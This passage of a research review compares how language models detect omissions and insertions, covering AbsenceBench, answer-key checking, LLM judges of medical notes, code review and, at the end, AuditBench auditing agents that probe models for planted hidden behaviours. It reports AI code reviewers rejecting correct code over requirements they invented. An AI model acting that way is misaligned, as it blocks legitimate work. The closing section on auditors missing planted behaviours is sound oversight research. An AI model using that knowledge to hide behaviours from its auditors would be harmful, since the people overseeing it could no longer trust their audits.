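| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

No model scored above 40% on code, and Mixtral did worse on poems than it would have by copying them out in full. The two versions of a text together came to only about 5,000 tokens. At that length, Mixtral had a perfect score on an older test in which the model must find a single out-of-place sentence.

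To compare deletions with additions, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes at the same rate as they had deleted lines. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. When the models had to find deleted lines instead, they scored between 30% and 74% on the poems and between 29% and 36% on the code.

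This is a large difference, but the two tasks are not exact reverses of each other. A line from Harry Potter looks out of place in a poem or a program even to a reader who never sees the original. A deleted line was an ordinary part of the text, so a reader can identify it only by comparing the two versions. A fairer test would keep the same two texts and swap their roles, as Treisman and Souther did with their circles. The model would get the short version as the original and the long one as the copy, and would have to list the lines added in the copy.

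### Attention and the missing token

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism language models use to relate one part of a text to another. Each token has a key, a set of numbers that works like a label. To process a token, the model forms a query, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and takes most of its information from the best matches. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy to match.

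They tested this by putting a marker wherever they had deleted a line. The marker was either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three kinds of document.

| Model | No marker | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 54.5 |

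The markers raised scores by an average of 35.7% in relative terms, or about 16 percentage points. Both markers helped every model on every kind of document.

The result fits the attention account, but a marker gives attention a target and also reveals where the gap is. A model that finds a marker can look up the neighboring lines in the original and copy whatever stands between them, without comparing the rest of the two texts. If the lack of a token were the whole problem, marking every gap should have brought scores close to those for inserted lines, but GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 50.4% on poems with the better marker. Fu and colleagues say only that the missing token is at least one part of the problem. The marker can't help someone evaluating a document because, as Fox and colleagues point out, anyone who knew where to put it would already know where the gap was.

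The deleted line also still has its tokens and keys in the original. A model could search the copy for each line of the original, but the hard step would be registering that a line has no match. Standard attention is poorly suited to this because its weights always add up to one, so even when no token matches well, the model still draws on the closest matches. Most language models also attend only to earlier tokens, so if the copy comes after the original, they can compare the two only while reading the copy or writing the answer. This may be one reason why the reasoning models in the study often wrote several times as much text as the document contained. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing the original.

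Models can notice some absences even though the missing item has no token. While preparing the tests for *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), researchers removed one element from each of several sets and asked models to name it. For ten of the study's 22 sets, every model answered correctly every time, regardless of which element was missing or how the rest were ordered. It helps to know exactly what should be there, as with the card suit missing from a list of the other three or the missing J in an alphabetical row of letters.

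### Keeping two long texts aligned

Deletions may also be hard to find because models lose their place when they compare long texts. When Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines, text length accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, but only 19% on numbers and 8% on code. Length therefore does not explain why code is the hardest of the three.

Even copying a text is difficult for recent models. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings exactly, such as long runs of 0s and 1s. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy on longer ones was often well below 50%.

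Wen and colleagues propose that a model copying text keeps its place by looking for an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written, then copying whatever came next, rather than by counting. If similar passages occur in several places, it can jump to the wrong one. In strings of 1,000 characters, accuracy fell as exact repetition increased. The researchers attribute this to how models encode each token's position. Small models they trained with a different encoding, which arranges text in rows and columns, copied perfectly even when the strings were hundreds of times longer than those in training.

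A model that loses its place while copying will probably also have trouble identifying which line of a 500-line poem is missing from the copy. This problem would affect inserted lines just as much if they looked like the rest of the poem, whereas a model can spot a line from Harry Potter without aligning the two versions. But Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive strings, and most poems are far less repetitive. Their experiment shows that current models can misalign text, but not how much this contributes to the AbsenceBench scores.

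*Attention Overflow* (2024) describes a task that can help tell the two problems apart. The model gets a shuffled list, such as the numbers 1 to 8 without the 2, and has to name the missing item. If it answers "6", which is on the list, it has failed to keep track of what is on the list. The study counts such answers separately from other mistakes.

When Fu and colleagues put the instructions after the two documents instead of before them, all three models they tested did worse. Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%. When the instructions come first, a model can check for gaps as it processes the documents. Similarly, in the experiment with line drawings, people who expected a test were better at noticing deletions.

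Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that long gaps are easier because the model can copy out several deleted lines in a row. But F1 would fall even if the model's ability stayed the same, because there are more intact lines to list by mistake and fewer deleted lines to find. For example, a model that lists 80% of the deleted lines and wrongly lists 5% of the others would have an F1 of 86% if half the lines were missing, but 71% if one in ten were missing.

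### Newer models and comparison programs

These scores are old. In June 2026, the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place with 71.2%. The newest published scores appear to be in *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could rebuild published benchmarks from a standardized description. The researchers ran Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, on 3,278 of the AbsenceBench documents, once with the original prompts and once with more general ones.

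| Measure | Original prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on poems | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| F1 on numbers | 100% | 100% |
| F1 on code changes | 44.7% | 23.4% |
| Recall on code changes | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| Precision on code changes | 28.8% | 13.4% |

The model scored almost perfectly on the poems and numbers. On code, it found nearly every deleted line but scored low because of false alarms. The average code change was missing fewer than four lines, but the model listed 13 with the original prompts and 26 with the general ones. The original prompt for code tells the model to consider only the changed lines, which probably explains the smaller number. Someone who saw only the F1 scores could conclude that the model overlooked most omissions. Fu and colleagues report only F1, so the older models they tested may also have had low scores on code because of false alarms.

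The way researchers run the test can matter as much as the model. In the first attempt for *Croissant Tasks*, the model stopped following its instructions in long prompts, and F1 over all documents was 71.3% with the original prompts and 58.6% with the general ones. The researchers then split the work into chunks of 80 rows, checked that each chunk came back complete and in order, and reran those that failed. The scores rose to 96.1% and 91.6%. The reruns make the comparison with the 2025 scores inexact, but the size of the increase suggests that some of the apparent failure to detect omissions came from difficulty handling a large batch of work.

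As Fu and colleagues note, a simple program could find the deleted lines in time proportional to the length of the text. An agent with the complete original could run a file-comparison program instead of looking for the deletions by reading, but the program would be of little use if the copy were a paraphrase and of no use without the original. Fu and colleagues regard AbsenceBench as a minimum requirement for this reason. A model could pass it and still fail to notice a missing step in an argument.

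### Missing entries in answer keys

An answer key lists every answer that a grader should accept. If a valid entry is missing, the grader marks a correct answer wrong. Chen and colleagues built 240 keys from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each item gave a definition and an example sentence, and its key listed the three to eight words that WordNet records for that meaning. Models reviewed each key in three versions: a correct one, one with two wrong words added, and one with two valid words removed. They could propose both removing and adding words.

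| Model | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions recovered | Words taken out per sound key | Words put in per sound key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The 7B and 14B models caught planted extras about six or seven times as often as planted omissions. They added about one word to each sound key, so the difference was not simply due to a failure to add words. They also removed about two valid words from each sound key, so they must have caught some of the extras by luck. The 72B model recovered more omissions, but it added more than five words to keys with nothing removed. Some of those additions may have been correct, because WordNet doesn't list every synonym.

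To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a mechanical task whose correct answers nobody can dispute. The reviewer saw a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key meant to list every word that fits the rule. GPT-5.1 reviewed 114 of these keys and all 240 synonym keys.

| Task | Planted error | Caught | Sound keys with the same kind of edit | Difference (95% interval) |
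|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rule | Extra | 94% | 64% | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.40) |
| Mechanical rule | Omission | 64% | 54% | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.20) |
| Synonyms | Extra | 86% | 65% | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) |
| Synonyms | Omission | 57% | 84% | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.21) |

GPT-5.1 recovered more than half of the omissions in both tasks, but this raw rate overstates its ability to detect them, because it also added words to 54% of the sound keys in the mechanical task and 84% of those in the synonym task. Once Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarms, its detection of extras is clearly above zero in both tasks. For omissions, the interval includes zero in the mechanical task, and the result is negative in the synonym task because the model added words to sound keys more often than it recovered missing words.

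This correction is probably too harsh. The model got credit for an omission only if it named the missing word, but any added word counted as a false alarm. Suppose six of the 15 words fit the rule and the key omits two of them. That leaves 11 words that are not on the key, so a reviewer that adds one at random has a 1 in 11 chance of naming a given missing word. It would have to add seven random words to reach GPT-5.1's 64%, so the model was probably not just guessing. A better measure would compare how often the model adds words that fit the rule and how often it adds words that don't.

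The same objection applies to the figures for extras, because any removal from a sound key counted as a false alarm. Both the raw and the corrected rates are higher for extras than for omissions, and in the mechanical task the corrected intervals for extras and omissions do not overlap. The direction of the asymmetry is therefore better established than its size.

### Why checking the entries cannot prove a key complete

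Chen and colleagues also give a formal argument for why omissions are harder to rule out than extras. They assume the reviewer has a perfect dictionary for checking whether any word belongs on the key. The reviewer can check one word at a time, and only a limited number of times.

Suppose an answer key for "to start" lists "begin", "commence" and "finish". A reviewer who checks each word will learn that "finish" is wrong. If the key lists only "begin" and "commence", checking each word won't tell the reviewer whether the key is complete or missing a word.

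| Question to the dictionary | Answer if the key is complete | Answer if "initiate" is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does "begin" belong? | Yes | Yes |
| Does "commence" belong? | Yes | Yes |
| Does "initiate" belong? | No | Yes |

The answers about the two written words are the same in both cases. The reviewer can distinguish the cases only by asking about "initiate", which requires thinking of the word first.

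The general proof works the same way. Suppose N possible words are not on the key, and the reviewer asks fewer than N questions. At least one of those words never comes up. Two complete sets that differ only in that word would give the same answers, so the reviewer cannot know which is right. Finding every extra, by contrast, takes only as many questions as there are words on the key.

The argument shows that the reviewer cannot prove a key complete, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer will notice a gap. A reviewer with a good vocabulary may think of "initiate" at once. The argument also applies to people as much as to language models, so it doesn't identify a weakness specific to models.

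The argument also assumes that the reviewer has neither a complete list of candidates nor a count. A reviewer who knows that the key should have three words can see that one is missing, though not which one. A reviewer with a complete list of 15 candidates can find the missing word with 15 questions. GPT-5.1 had such a list in the mechanical task, so the argument can't explain why the model had difficulty there. It also can't explain the AbsenceBench results, because the original document is a complete list of what the copy should contain.

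Written entries are not always easy to check either. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* describes counterintuitive mistakes on simple questions about set membership, such as whether the set of hearts, diamonds, clubs and spades contains "North". Its preliminary experiments found more errors with larger sets.

When reviewers only strike out entries, each round can make an answer key more accurate, but it leaves every gap in place. Chen and colleagues report some evidence of this from a system that produced school test questions. Among the fill-in-the-blank questions that failed evaluation, the automated evaluator attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. As the system reviewed its own keys, wrong entries decreased and omissions increased. This evidence is weak, however, because the evaluator confirmed only 25% of its failing verdicts on such questions when it judged them again.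 Chen and colleagues did not test whether a reviewer would do better with a count of the expected entries or a checklist of categories to cover.

### When reasoning closes the gap

Chen and colleagues also compared how well models judge whether a word belongs to a set with how well they write the set out. They used the same kind of 15-word lists. In one condition, the model judged each word separately. In the other, it listed all the words that fit the rule in a single answer. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1.

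| Model | Judging each word | Writing the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |

Even a low reasoning setting closed the gap for GPT-5.1 (the interval for the remaining gap includes zero) and more than halved it for Claude. Chen and colleagues think reasoning lets a model apply the rule to one word at a time before it answers.

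The models without reasoning could state the rule but had difficulty applying it to the whole list in a single pass. When Chen and colleagues asked for a short program that states the rule, even the smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.999, compared with 0.259 when it wrote the list itself. Asking for a "true" or "false" beside every word raised the 14B model's score from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below the 0.761 it reached when it judged each word in a separate question.

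Reasoning was less reliable when there was no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues asked models to write test suites for 80 programming problems. A test suite is a set of checks that a program must pass to count as correct. The models' suites often contained wrong expected outputs or requirements that the task had never mentioned. These commissions made the suites reject correct programs, causing omissions from the set of accepted programs. With reasoning, the F1 score of Claude's suites rose from 0.650 to 0.864, but its direct judgments of the same programs scored 0.960. The score of GPT-5.1's suites fell from 0.558 to 0.477 with reasoning, a drop small enough to be chance.

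Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning on the synonym task, where the model has to come up with the words itself. They had a model write ten lists for each item, merge them, and check every word, but the final lists were not consistently better than a single attempt. At every model size, the merged lists left out at least 45% of the valid words, so the model never checked those words.

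## Language models as judges of incomplete documents

Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on medical notes. The judges could read the transcript of the consultation, whereas someone who reviews an answer key has to think of the missing word unaided. Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to the work of an automated auditor, because the judge sees one note at a time without being told which fact to look for, and some notes have no omission.

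The notes stand in for the output of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. Omissions are the main fault of these programs, making up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite.

### Building notes with a known gap

The experiment needed pairs of notes that differ in a single fact, and a reliable record of what each consultation established. Public collections of simulated consultations include notes written by clinicians, but these may be too inaccurate to serve as that record. When Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, it found at least one material error in every note, with an average of 10.7 in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. In the British notes, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Other notes stated a guess as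 a certainty, as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

If these notes were used as the standard, a judge that correctly reported a missing fact would seem to have raised a false alarm. But clinicians might not count every discrepancy as a fault, because the model applied a strict rubric and the British notes are brief by design.

The researchers therefore derived the key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and the list then went through three further model checks for mistakes. A model then produced the sound version by correcting the clinician's note until it agreed with the list. The researchers made the flawed version by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one statement. To test the listing step, they ran it on 27 consultations that came with their own lists of facts, and it recovered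 646 of the 650 facts.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the medical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks, so the test includes partial removals. It has 293 omissions, 202 commissions and 112 sound notes. In 150 of the omissions, no trace of the fact remains. In 86, a fragment remains, and in 57, the fact is still fully stated elsewhere in the note.

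All the commissions came from an earlier round of construction than most of the omissions, so the two kinds of flaw may differ in more than direction. The AUC of about 0.8 on medical texts with wrong statements, mentioned earlier, supports the result for commissions, because physicians had labeled those errors independently. The same judge reached only 0.575 on the omissions, and no such check exists for that result.

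### Eight ordinary judges

Fox and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, with reasoning switched off, and varied three things. They told it either to check only whether the transcript supports the note, or to check also whether anything important is missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
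|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
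| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Four of these judges had no instruction to look for omissions, so their scores near 0.5 mostly reflect their instructions. The other four are a fairer test because they were told that completeness counts. They still scored only between 0.54 and 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions, so the instruction did not remove the asymmetry.

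The judges did worse on single notes than on pairs. The judge that best detected omissions in pairs caught 8.3% of them in single notes and flagged 6.5% of the sound notes. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness caught about 40% of omissions, but they also flagged about 32% of the sound notes. Even that difference could be due to chance if repeated judgments of the same note are counted as one. A different threshold would not have helped much, since no judge had an AUC above 0.575 on omissions.

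The result depends partly on the model. When Fox and colleagues gave two of the eight prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the asymmetry was about as large, with 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But the Gemini judge that scored both support and completeness caught about 20% of the omissions with about 2% false alarms, much better than GPT-5.4 did with the same prompt. Gemini doesn't let users turn reasoning off entirely, so the improvement may come from reasoning or from the model itself.

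Other research mostly agrees. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Dahlberg and colleagues (2026), in which a clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to altered statements, in three languages. They also cite a study of mental health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues (2026) that found the opposite. That study used F1, which depends on how common each kind of flaw is, so it doesn't directly contradict the others.

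### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

The table also shows the effects of three attempted remedies. Telling the judge to check completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average, but it increased false alarms as well as detections. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no also added about 0.05 and made the judge flag fewer notes of both kinds. Asking eight times added less than 0.04 and cost eight times as much.

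Fox and colleagues also reworded the prompt of a judge that their company uses in its product. Deleting the prompt's statement that omissions are not errors did not help, but adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the researchers' 10% limit for practical use.

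Finally, they used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and propose a new version, and keeps versions that score better. In the most careful of three attempts, they used 45 consultations to develop prompts, another 20 to select the best ones, and 47 new ones to test them. The best new prompt for judging whole notes gained 7.3 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations but only 0.4 on the 47. The best prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points on the 20 but lost 2.3 on the 47. Neither prompt made a reliable difference, though the results on the 20 consultations alone would have supported adopting both.

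*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), by DeLucia and colleagues, reports a similar failure on another task, judging whether a medical chatbot's reply is complete. AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across three models and two sets of clinician-labeled replies. More detailed rubrics and worked examples shifted the models' thresholds but did not help the models rank the replies better. At a threshold that caught 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all replies.

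When a judge and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, and 30.2% of the time their concerns were entirely different. A judge can therefore get credit for detecting an omission it didn't find. The study supports the finding that judges are poor at detecting omissions, but it can't show whether there is an asymmetry because it had no commissions for comparison.

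None of the GPT-5.4 judges described so far could reason before answering, so these tests may have missed a remedy. In the first of the three GEPA attempts, the winning prompt included an instruction to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A model that has to answer immediately can hardly do this.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

An omission leaves no text in the note for a judge to point to, which fits the attention account of the AbsenceBench results. Enumerate-then-check gives the judge something to look for by replacing "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about whether a particular fact is there. Fox and colleagues built one version as a pipeline of separate model calls:

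1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so gaps in the note can't influence the list.
2. Another model removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or unsuitable for a note, which leaves about 38. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge gets the note and the numbered list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
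4. A further call looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overrule the judge only by quoting the passage of the note that contains the fact.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

For example, if a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, the judge has to decide whether the note records it. If the note doesn't, the judge flags the allergy by name, so a doctor can check that one point without rereading everything.

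The last step matters because a single missing fact lowers a note's average coverage only slightly. Sound notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On 47 consultations set aside for testing, flagging notes whose average coverage fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same answers. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing those results, but it did about as well on the other consultations. On the full test, the pipeline caught 24.6% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

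The other version uses the prompt that GEPA wrote, now with a large reasoning allowance. It scores each note in a single call, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. By majority vote over three runs, it caught 36.9% of the omissions with 6.2% false alarms. One run costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 notes, 200 of which have an omission like those in the test. The pipeline would flag about 49 of the 200 and 22 of the other 800. The single prompt would flag about 74 of the 200 and 50 of the other 800. The pipeline would therefore miss about 151 incomplete notes, and the single prompt about 126.

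The pipeline's coverage score doesn't drop when a note contains an invented fact, and its paired discrimination on commissions was only 0.66. A clinic that used the pipeline would need a separate judge for false statements. The single prompt scored 0.98 on commissions, so it avoids this problem.

### The list, the separate checks and the reasoning

Unlike an ordinary judge, the pipeline has a list of facts and has to give a verdict on each one. To separate these two effects, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for a single score. They also varied the amount of reasoning. The table shows paired discrimination on the 131 omissions from the 47 test consultations.

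| What the judge does | Reasoning | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one score | None | 0.570 |
| Gives one score, with the list of facts | None | 0.634 |
| Gives one score | High | 0.670 |
| Gives one score, with the list of facts | High | 0.699 |
| Gives a verdict on each listed fact | None | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about 30% of the difference between the ordinary judge and the pipeline, and Fox and colleagues attribute the rest to the separate verdicts. This split is approximate, because the 0.634 comes from one run and other runs of ordinary judges on these notes varied by about 0.1. A single score also loses information. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores across all 198 notes.

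The list has to contain specific facts from the transcript. G-Eval, a standard method that splits a judgment into general criteria, scored 0.568 on the full set of omissions. A simpler method that checked about 62 facts from each transcript scored 0.817. But this method usually flags a note if any fact is missing, so it flagged 98.7% of the sound notes.

Reasoning alone closed about half of the gap between the ordinary judge and the pipeline. It helped some prompts much more than others, and added only 0.013 to the score of the best handwritten prompt. It helped less here than in the answer-key experiments, where it almost closed the gap on lists with a simple rule. Reasoning raised scores on the small sample of commissions even more than on omissions, which widened the asymmetry.

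These results also weaken the case for the GEPA prompt. With the same reasoning allowance, it scored 0.669, while the plain request to check support and completeness scored 0.670. The simple flagging rule requires sound notes to get a perfect 10, and Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also give them that score. The evidence that listing facts first improves detection is therefore much stronger for the pipeline than for the single prompt.

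### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither version can reliably detect the 57 omissions in which the main statement of a fact is gone but a full restatement remains. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate. Extra reasoning did not help. In nearly all these cases, the restatement is under a different heading. For example, a doctor may have recorded an examination finding in both the examination section and the final assessment, but it now appears only in the assessment.

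The judge is arguably right to pass these notes, since they still contain the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that a reader would have to go through the whole note to find it, and they suggest checking each section separately. Whether the fact counts as omitted depends on how doctors use the note. Without these 57 cases, the pipeline's detection rate would be about 31% and the single prompt's about 44%, so both would still miss more than half.

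### Whether the test favors the winning method

Fox and colleagues built the test by listing facts from a transcript and checking them against a note. The pipeline finds omissions in the same way, so its advantage could come from sharing the test's definition of an omission. The researchers give three pieces of evidence against this explanation. The recipe with 62 facts used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, and did as well as the pipeline on the same notes. The listing step recovered nearly all the facts in the consultations that the researchers had written themselves. One of the researchers, a physician, also judged ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which verdict, the physician sided with the pipeline every time.

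These replies make it unlikely that the pipeline did better only because it used the same model or prompts as the test. They don't settle whether clinicians would consider the omissions faults. The recipe also lists facts from a transcript, and the physician had designed the test. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that no outside clinician has confirmed that the omissions are failures of documentation, and call this the main open question about their results. They also cite a study by DeLucia and colleagues, which supports the claim that ordinary judges fail but did not test the pipeline.

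The researchers also have a commercial interest, since they work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They have released the prompts, the test pairs and the judgments on them.

A set of 261 notes from three commercial scribes offers a partly independent test. A panel of models confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found none in the other 174. The researchers applied each method's existing rule.

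| Judge | Test notes: detected / false alarms | Commercial notes: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% |

Both enumerate-then-check methods flagged far more notes of each kind, because a real note usually lacks several facts. Here the pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, compared with 1.1 in the test. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the inspection missed.

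With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% with a 5.2% false-alarm rate. It caught slightly more than the ordinary judge, with about half the false-alarm rate. The researchers chose that threshold on the same notes, so these results are probably better than they would be on new notes. The pipeline flagged 45 of the notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of these it named what appeared to be the same fact as the panel. Enumerate-then-check therefore seems to help outside the constructed test, but its error rates on that test don't carry over to real notes.

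### Human reviewers

Physicians also miss most planted errors, but may not miss omissions more often than other errors. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

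Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that the asymmetry is specific to machine judges rather than an unavoidable part of reviewing. They call the comparison only indicative, and four planted errors are too few to rule out a sizable difference. The tasks also differed, since the physicians edited draft messages while the LLM judges compared a note with a transcript. People show directional asymmetries in visual search and in learning, as with the feature-positive effect, so human document review is probably not entirely free of them.

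The other human detection rates in Fox and colleagues' review vary with the difficulty of the task. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of the omissions in a summary. In one by Shen and colleagues (2026), twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The surrounding text made these missing words easier to notice. The enumerate-then-check methods have detection rates close to those of Biro's physicians and lower than those of the clinicians and radiologists.

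Physicians notice some omissions when they use AI summaries in their work. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians, who complained of missing information more often than of invented information. The comments don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the omissions that the physicians overlooked.

### Missing behavior in code review

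Code review is a useful comparison because running a program can settle whether something is missing. The available studies show how reviewers handle missing behavior, but they can't establish an asymmetry because they don't compare omissions and commissions under equal conditions.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in open-source software. Of these, 101 failed hidden tests. In 76 of the failures, the code change, or patch, lacked some required behavior. In 16 the model had changed nothing, and in 9 it had broken something that used to work. Model reviewers that saw only the patch did poorly on a set of nine omissions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters accepted all nine, and GPT-4.1 had a detection rate of 27%.

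The models reviewing code detected omissions much more often when they were told what was missing. In 15 artificial cases, Guo and colleagues deleted part of a program's logic in a way that still let it run. Naming the missing part raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100%. An empty section in the same format did not produce this gain. However, this method required someone to know the missing part beforehand. On real patches, when a program supplied possible omissions that nobody had checked, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches and 86% of the good ones.

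With results from the official tests, two of six reviewers judged all 122 remaining patches correctly. Reviewers don't normally have those tests. When Guo and colleagues used automatically generated tests and checks for coding errors instead, the system caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good patches. As with the medical notes, a model can easily check a named item but has difficulty producing a complete list without many false leads.

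"Omission" is also a looser category in code than in medical notes. One of the patches was supposed to make a program reject any value other than true or false. It added a check, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the program still accepted 1. Guo and colleagues count this as an omission because the required behavior is missing. A reviewer could still point to the faulty line, which isn't possible when a note leaves out an allergy.

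Language models can also report omissions that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) analyzed 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half of them, the model alleged a logic error, a category that includes claims of "missing steps", often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Models also rejected code for not meeting requirements that they had added themselves.

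A reviewer who doesn't know the relevant rule can't see some gaps. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested four AI reviewers on a program that violated a medical billing rule, under which a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. The rule appears in published guidelines but can't be inferred from the program, and each reviewer missed the violation in all five attempts. In another program, an unused import (a line that loads a tool the program never uses) hinted at the fault. One reviewer found the fault in all five attempts with that line in place, but only twice after the researchers removed it.

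A reviewer may also notice a defect and still approve the code. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting, but it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Counting only its verdicts would therefore overstate how many defects it overlooked.

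## Automated audits of model behaviour

An LLM judge reads text it is given, but an automated auditor has to decide what to ask the model to get text to read. It can therefore overlook a missing behavior either by never creating a situation that calls for it or by creating one and not noticing that the behavior is absent. Researchers usually test auditors by planting a behavior in a model and counting how often the auditor finds it. Most of the planted behaviors are things the model does, so the evidence on how well auditors notice what a model fails to do is mostly indirect.

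### How an auditing agent works

The agent in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5 with a set of instructions and tools for chatting with the target model. It can set the target's standing instructions, send it messages and continue a conversation over several turns. Sheshadri and colleagues told it to work in a loop:

1. Send varied prompts and collect clues.
2. Write a ranked shortlist of suspected behaviors.
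3. Test each suspicion with small contrasts, such as the suspected trigger, a similar prompt that differs in one respect, and a neutral prompt.
4. Record each candidate in a file, with its trigger, verbatim quotes as evidence, and similar prompts that did not set it off.

Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it cuts its list to ten candidates. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks whether any of them matches the true description.

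The last step is awkward if the target leaves out warnings for people on blood thinners, because the agent could quote a whole reply as evidence but no passage in it would show the fault.

The instructions may help the agent notice such gaps, because they list caveats, caution and pushback among the things to compare between replies. But they also rule out ordinary refusals and limits on ability as the planted behavior, so the agent may dismiss a real loss of ability.

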